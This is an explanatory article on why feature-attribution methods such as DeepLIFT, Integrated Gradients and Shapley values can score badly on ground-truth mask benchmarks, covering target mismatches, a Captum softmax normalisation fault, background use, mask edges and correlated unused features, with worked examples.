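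A mask can also be right for a class's logit but wrong for its probability. Suppose a picture contains a cat, which adds 3 to the "cat" logit, and a dog, which adds 2 to the "dog" logit. A mask of the cat alone is right for the "cat" logit, because ablation attributes 3 to the cat and 0 to the dog. But removing the dog raises the probability of "cat" from 0.731 to 0.953. When the target is that probability, ablation attributes 0.612 to the cat and −0.222 to the dog, and the mass accuracy on absolute values is only 0.73.

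Arras and colleagues think researchers may slightly overstate the demand that a heatmap for one class ignore the other objects in a picture. An ordinary image classifier detects the features of every class in the same layers and separates the classes only at the end, so similar heatmaps for different classes are not surprising.

Running the replacement test on the exact output that the attribution method explains checks for a mismatch. In the softmax example, replacing the third feature changes the logit but not the probability, so the mask is valid only for the probability.

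### DeepLIFT and Captum

DeepLIFT's results on the handcrafted uncertainty networks reflect both a wrong target and a software fault. Lee and colleagues ran the method in three ways.

| Target | Mask error |
|---|---|
| Softmax output, Captum's default | 62.9 ± 80.5 |
| Logit | 0.991 ± 0.016 |
| Logit, with normalisation | 0.000 ± 0.000 |

The second row shows the mismatch just described. The third adds the normalisation that DeepLIFT's inventors recommend for logits, subtracting the mean contribution. According to Lee and colleagues, Captum instead normalised contributions to softmax outputs but not to logits.

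The older Captum code also subtracted the wrong mean. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule divides the change in a unit's output by the change in its input. For softmax, Captum divided the change in the chosen class's probability by the change in that class's logit. With a baseline of zeros, this ratio is (0.731 − 0.5) / 8 = 0.029 in the example, so the common feature would receive 6 × 0.029 = 0.173 before normalisation. The code then subtracted an average over all the classes and all the examples in the batch (the group the software processes together), so one example's attributions depended on which other examples were in its batch.

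A second example is (1, 1, −0.66). The common feature now adds −1.98 to both logits, which become 0.02 and −0.98. The probabilities are the same as before, but the ratio is now 0.231 / 0.02 = 11.55. Working through the code by hand gives the following attributions for the common feature.

| Calculation | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Older code, one example at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Older code, both examples in one batch | −34.6 | −11.4 |
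| Probability, without the subtraction | 0.173 | −22.9 |
| First logit minus the mean logit | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the average of the two ratios is 5.79, so the first example's common feature receives 6 × (0.029 − 5.79) = −34.6. So a single example whose logit is close to its baseline value can distort the whole batch. This would explain why the mask error was so large and varied so much between the five trials.

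Captum has since removed the subtraction, and by June 2026 its softmax code returned the plain ratio. In December 2020, in a GitHub discussion that Lightrun reposted, a Captum developer found that the attributions seemed to add up to the change in output only under the rule for ordinary non-linear units, which has no subtraction. A user tried the developer's suggested change on a model with one hidden layer and reported a discrepancy of −8.5, after earlier seeing 1,294,020 on a BERT model with 12 hidden layers. The smaller network may account for part of the drop, and the discrepancy was larger with three hidden layers than with one.

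The release notes for Captum 0.8.0, which piwheels' *captum* page dates to March 2025, do not list a fix, so installations from that time or earlier may still contain the old step. Users can check for it in the softmax function in Captum's DeepLIFT file.

Even without the subtraction, DeepLIFT can give misleading attributions for softmax outputs. In the third row of the table, the common feature receives −22.9 and the first feature receives 23.1, which almost cancels it, although no change to any feature can move a probability by more than 1. The Rescale rule suits a unit with one input, such as a ReLU, but each softmax output depends on all the logits. When a model calls softmax as a function rather than a layer, Captum now breaks the calculation into simpler operations. By the same hand calculation, the common feature would then still receive about 0.20 in the first example and 0.47 in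 the second.

Explaining the logits with their mean subtracted is safer. One can do this once for the whole network by subtracting the average weight over the classes from each weight in the last linear layer. In the example, the weights become (1, −0.5, 0) and (−1, 0.5, 0), which removes the common feature from both logits without changing the probabilities.

Captum can also check whether DeepLIFT's attributions add up to the change in output, which catches different faults from mask error. Without the subtraction, the second example's attributions add up correctly to 0.231, so only the mask error reveals a problem. When the older code runs on one example at a time, the first example has a mask error of 0, but its attributions add up to 0.014 instead of 0.231.

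DeepLIFT software can have other faults of this kind. tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, from the documentation of a Python genomics package, explains that most implementations keep a list of the non-linear operations whose gradients they must replace. If a model contains an operation missing from the list, the attributions are wrong.

For instance, suppose a network applies ReLU to the same feature twice, first through a listed layer and then through an unlisted function, and subtracts the second result from the first. The output is always 0. With a baseline of −1 and a value of 1, the listed ReLU contributes 1, but the unlisted one contributes its plain gradient times the change, or 1 × 2 = 2. The feature therefore receives 1 − 2 = −1, giving a mask error of 1 that is due entirely to the software.

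### Networks that use the background

Sometimes the mask suits the target but the network uses features that the mask excludes. In the image test by Lee and colleagues, for example, the balanced dataset contains every combination of shape, background and colour equally often, while the imbalanced one links certain shapes to certain backgrounds.

Lee and colleagues generated 3,000 pictures for each dataset and kept a tenth for scoring. They trained a convolutional network with about 1 million parameters and a vision transformer with about 2 million, each from five random starts. The table gives mass accuracy on absolute attributions.

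| Method | Convolutional, balanced | Convolutional, imbalanced | Transformer, balanced | Transformer, imbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.944 | 0.522 | 0.708 | 0.575 |
| Input times gradient | 0.955 | 0.497 | 0.708 | 0.575 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.949 | 0.531 | 0.675 | 0.491 |
| Accuracy of the network | 0.862 | 0.925 | 0.818 | 0.958 |

If the networks trained on imbalanced data relied on the background, as Lee and colleagues conclude, the lower mass accuracy correctly reflects that reliance. The test pictures came from the same imbalanced data, so using the background would have helped in testing too. Testing the same networks on balanced pictures would show how much of their accuracy depended on the background.

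The convolutional network's scores also varied a lot around their averages. On the imbalanced data, the standard deviations were between 0.21 and 0.24, so some of the five networks probably relied on the background much more than others.

The transformer's score of about 0.70 on balanced data is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues suggest that it scores this way because it has no built-in preference for nearby pixels. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods, then larger ones, while a transformer divides the image into patches and can draw on any of them. This explains how a transformer could use the background, but it doesn't show that this one does. If it does, the attribution methods may be right, and if not, they have put about 30% of the attribution in the wrong place.

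Balancing the data ensures only that the background on its own carries no information about the shape. A network can still use background pixels to estimate the texture and cancel it, as with a suppressor. It might also have memorised some of its 2,400 training pictures, including their backgrounds. The difference in accuracy between the two architectures doesn't show whether either happened, since both accuracies had a standard deviation of about 0.12.

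Patch size may also matter. Suppose the patches are 16 pixels wide and the shape is a 32-pixel square centered in a three-by-three block of patches. The block has 48 × 48 = 2,304 pixels, while the mask, including its three-pixel contour, has 1,444. A map that spread its attribution evenly over the block would have a mass accuracy of 0.63, even though every patch in the block contains part of the shape.

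The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems. DeepLIFT and input times gradient have identical scores and standard deviations on the transformer. This would happen if Captum did not recognise the transformer's non-linear operations, because DeepLIFT with a zero baseline would then reduce to input times gradient. The transformer may therefore provide only two independent results instead of three.

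One could distinguish between these explanations by using XAI-Units to place the same shape in the same position on different backgrounds and measuring how much each network's class scores change. If the scores change more for the transformer, its lower mass accuracy at least partly reflects its use of the background. The test should also set the background to zero, the baseline for these attribution methods, because a network might treat all textures alike but respond differently to a blank background. Changing only the background pixels in patches that touch the shape would show how much the patch borders matter.

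### The blame problem

A low score alone cannot show whether the attribution method or the model is at fault. Lee and colleagues call this the blame problem, after a 2024 paper by Rahnama. The problem is worst with real photographs, because nobody can be sure which parts of the image a classifier uses.

Arras and colleagues mention classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and one that mistook a lush, hilly landscape for a herd of sheep. A correct explanation of the second mistake must highlight the landscape. Since the picture contains no sheep, a mask of the sheep would be empty and any non-zero map would have a mass accuracy of 0, the worst possible score, even though a correct explanation would be most useful for debugging the classifier in such a case.

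Arras and colleagues reduced this uncertainty by putting all the CLEVR-XAI objects on the same plain grey surface, so that the background could not help answer a question. The objects also often stand close together or partly hide one another, which makes it harder for a network to identify a shape from the empty space around it. Lee and colleagues removed the uncertainty for tabular data by using handcrafted networks. But they have no handcrafted network for images, so the blame problem still applies to the transformer's result.

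### Masks that cut off an edge

A mask that stops exactly at a shape's outline can be too small, even when the network uses only the outline, because an edge detector compares pixels on both sides. Suppose the detector subtracts the brightness of a pixel just outside the shape from that of the neighbouring pixel just inside. If the inside pixel has a brightness of 0.9 and the outside pixel 0.2, input times gradient gives the inside pixel 0.9 and the outside pixel −0.2. With a mask that ends at the edge, the mass accuracy is 0.9 / 1.1 = 0.82.

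For a dark shape on a bright background, the detector can instead subtract the inside pixel from the outside pixel. The outside pixel then receives 0.9 and the inside pixel −0.2, so the mass accuracy is only 0.18. Both explanations are correct, and both would have perfect mass accuracy if the mask were one pixel wider.

The three-pixel contour in XAI-Units solves this problem only for shallow networks. A three-by-three filter centred on the edge of a shape reaches one pixel beyond it, and each additional layer of such filters extends that reach by one pixel. The contour is therefore wide enough for three layers, but a deeper network can respond to pixels beyond the contour.

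Computing the score several times with progressively wider masks shows whether the border is responsible for a low score. For a 32-pixel square in a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, adding three pixels on each side raises the score of a uniform map only from 0.06 to 0.09. If the same widening raises a method's score from 0.60 to 0.90, most of the missing attribution was along the edge.

The next step is to change only the pixels in that border and see whether the output changes. If it does, the network uses them and the wider mask is justified. If it doesn't, the method has spread attribution past the edge without good reason, and a wider mask would hide the error. Reporting the score at both widths shows how much it depends on the border.

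### Unused features that carry information

A method can also be correct under its own definition when it gives attribution to a feature that the replacement test shows has no effect on the output. Shapley values computed from conditional expectations do this. In the earlier four-feature example, they gave the copied feature 0.75. Sundararajan and Najmi criticised this behaviour in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2020).

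The feature need not be an exact copy. Suppose a model computes βx₁ and ignores x₂, and both features are normally distributed with a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ. Learning x₂ first changes the expected output by βρx₂. Learning it after x₁ changes nothing. Averaged over the two orders, x₂ receives

½βρx₂,

and the mask error approaches ¼β²ρ² over many examples. With β = 2, this is 0.64 for a correlation of 0.8 and 0.09 for a correlation of 0.3.

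If x₁ has several unused copies, they share the credit equally with it. The next table uses β = 2 and x₁ = 1, so the output is 2.

| Unused copies | Attribution of each | Mask error | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.1 |

As the number of copies grows, mask error improves because each copy receives less attribution, but mass accuracy gets worse because the copies together receive more. Both scores are computed from the same correctly calculated values.

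One can test for this by shuffling x₂ between examples in the data used to estimate the expectations, without changing the network. Shuffling removes the correlation, so a correct conditional Shapley value for x₂ drops to zero. The original attribution must then have come from the data. Interventional Shapley values computed on the unshuffled data should also be zero for x₂.

This justification does not apply to every method with "SHAP" in its name. According to Captum's documentation, DeepLiftShap, which averages DeepLIFT attributions over several baselines, assumes that the features are independent. Correlation with a used feature therefore does not justify the attribution it gives to an unused one. For methods that use conditional expectations, whether such attribution counts as an error depends on what the user wants to know, as in the dispute over suppressors.

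### Finding the cause of a bad score

The target is worth checking first because doing so takes almost no effort. The evaluator needs to know whether the software explained a logit or a probability, for which class, and relative to which baseline. If the mask is for the probability but the attributions are for a logit, the attributions should be recomputed for the difference from the mean logit.

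If the score is still bad, the next step is to run the replacement test on the masked features. In a picture, it helps to test the border separately from the distant background. If the output changes, the network uses at least some of the masked features, and part or all of their attribution may be correct. Comparing the size of the change with the size of the attribution helps show how much. For example, an ablation score of 0.3 is too high for a feature that changes a probability by at most 0.01.

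If the output does not change, an evaluator can check whether the method gives credit for correlations in the data. If the method does not, the evaluator can repeat the test on a handcrafted network with the same target, baseline and number of samples. The evaluator can prove from that network's weights that the masked features are irrelevant, so the network's use of them cannot explain a bad score.

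A method that scores well on the handcrafted network may still have trouble with more complicated networks. KernelSHAP, for example, had no measurable mask error on the handcrafted uncertainty networks but a small one on the trained networks. Increasing the number of samples would show whether that error comes from sampling.

A bad score on a handcrafted network may also be specific to how that network is wired. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, input times gradient had a mean squared error of 3.287 on the handcrafted networks for the logical OR, but only 0.066 on the trained ones. Gradient-based methods also did worse on the handcrafted networks for conflicting features. Lee and colleagues speculate that a trained network spreads the conflict over several units, so fewer of the gradients are cut off. These results are a reason to build a second network that computes the same function with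 different weights.

Running another implementation, or following the inventors' instructions step by step, helps show whether the method itself caused an error. If the error disappears, as it did for DeepLIFT on normalised logits, the software or its settings caused it. If two independent implementations both give attribution to a feature that provably has no effect on the target, and neither more samples nor a different wiring removes that attribution, the method is at fault.
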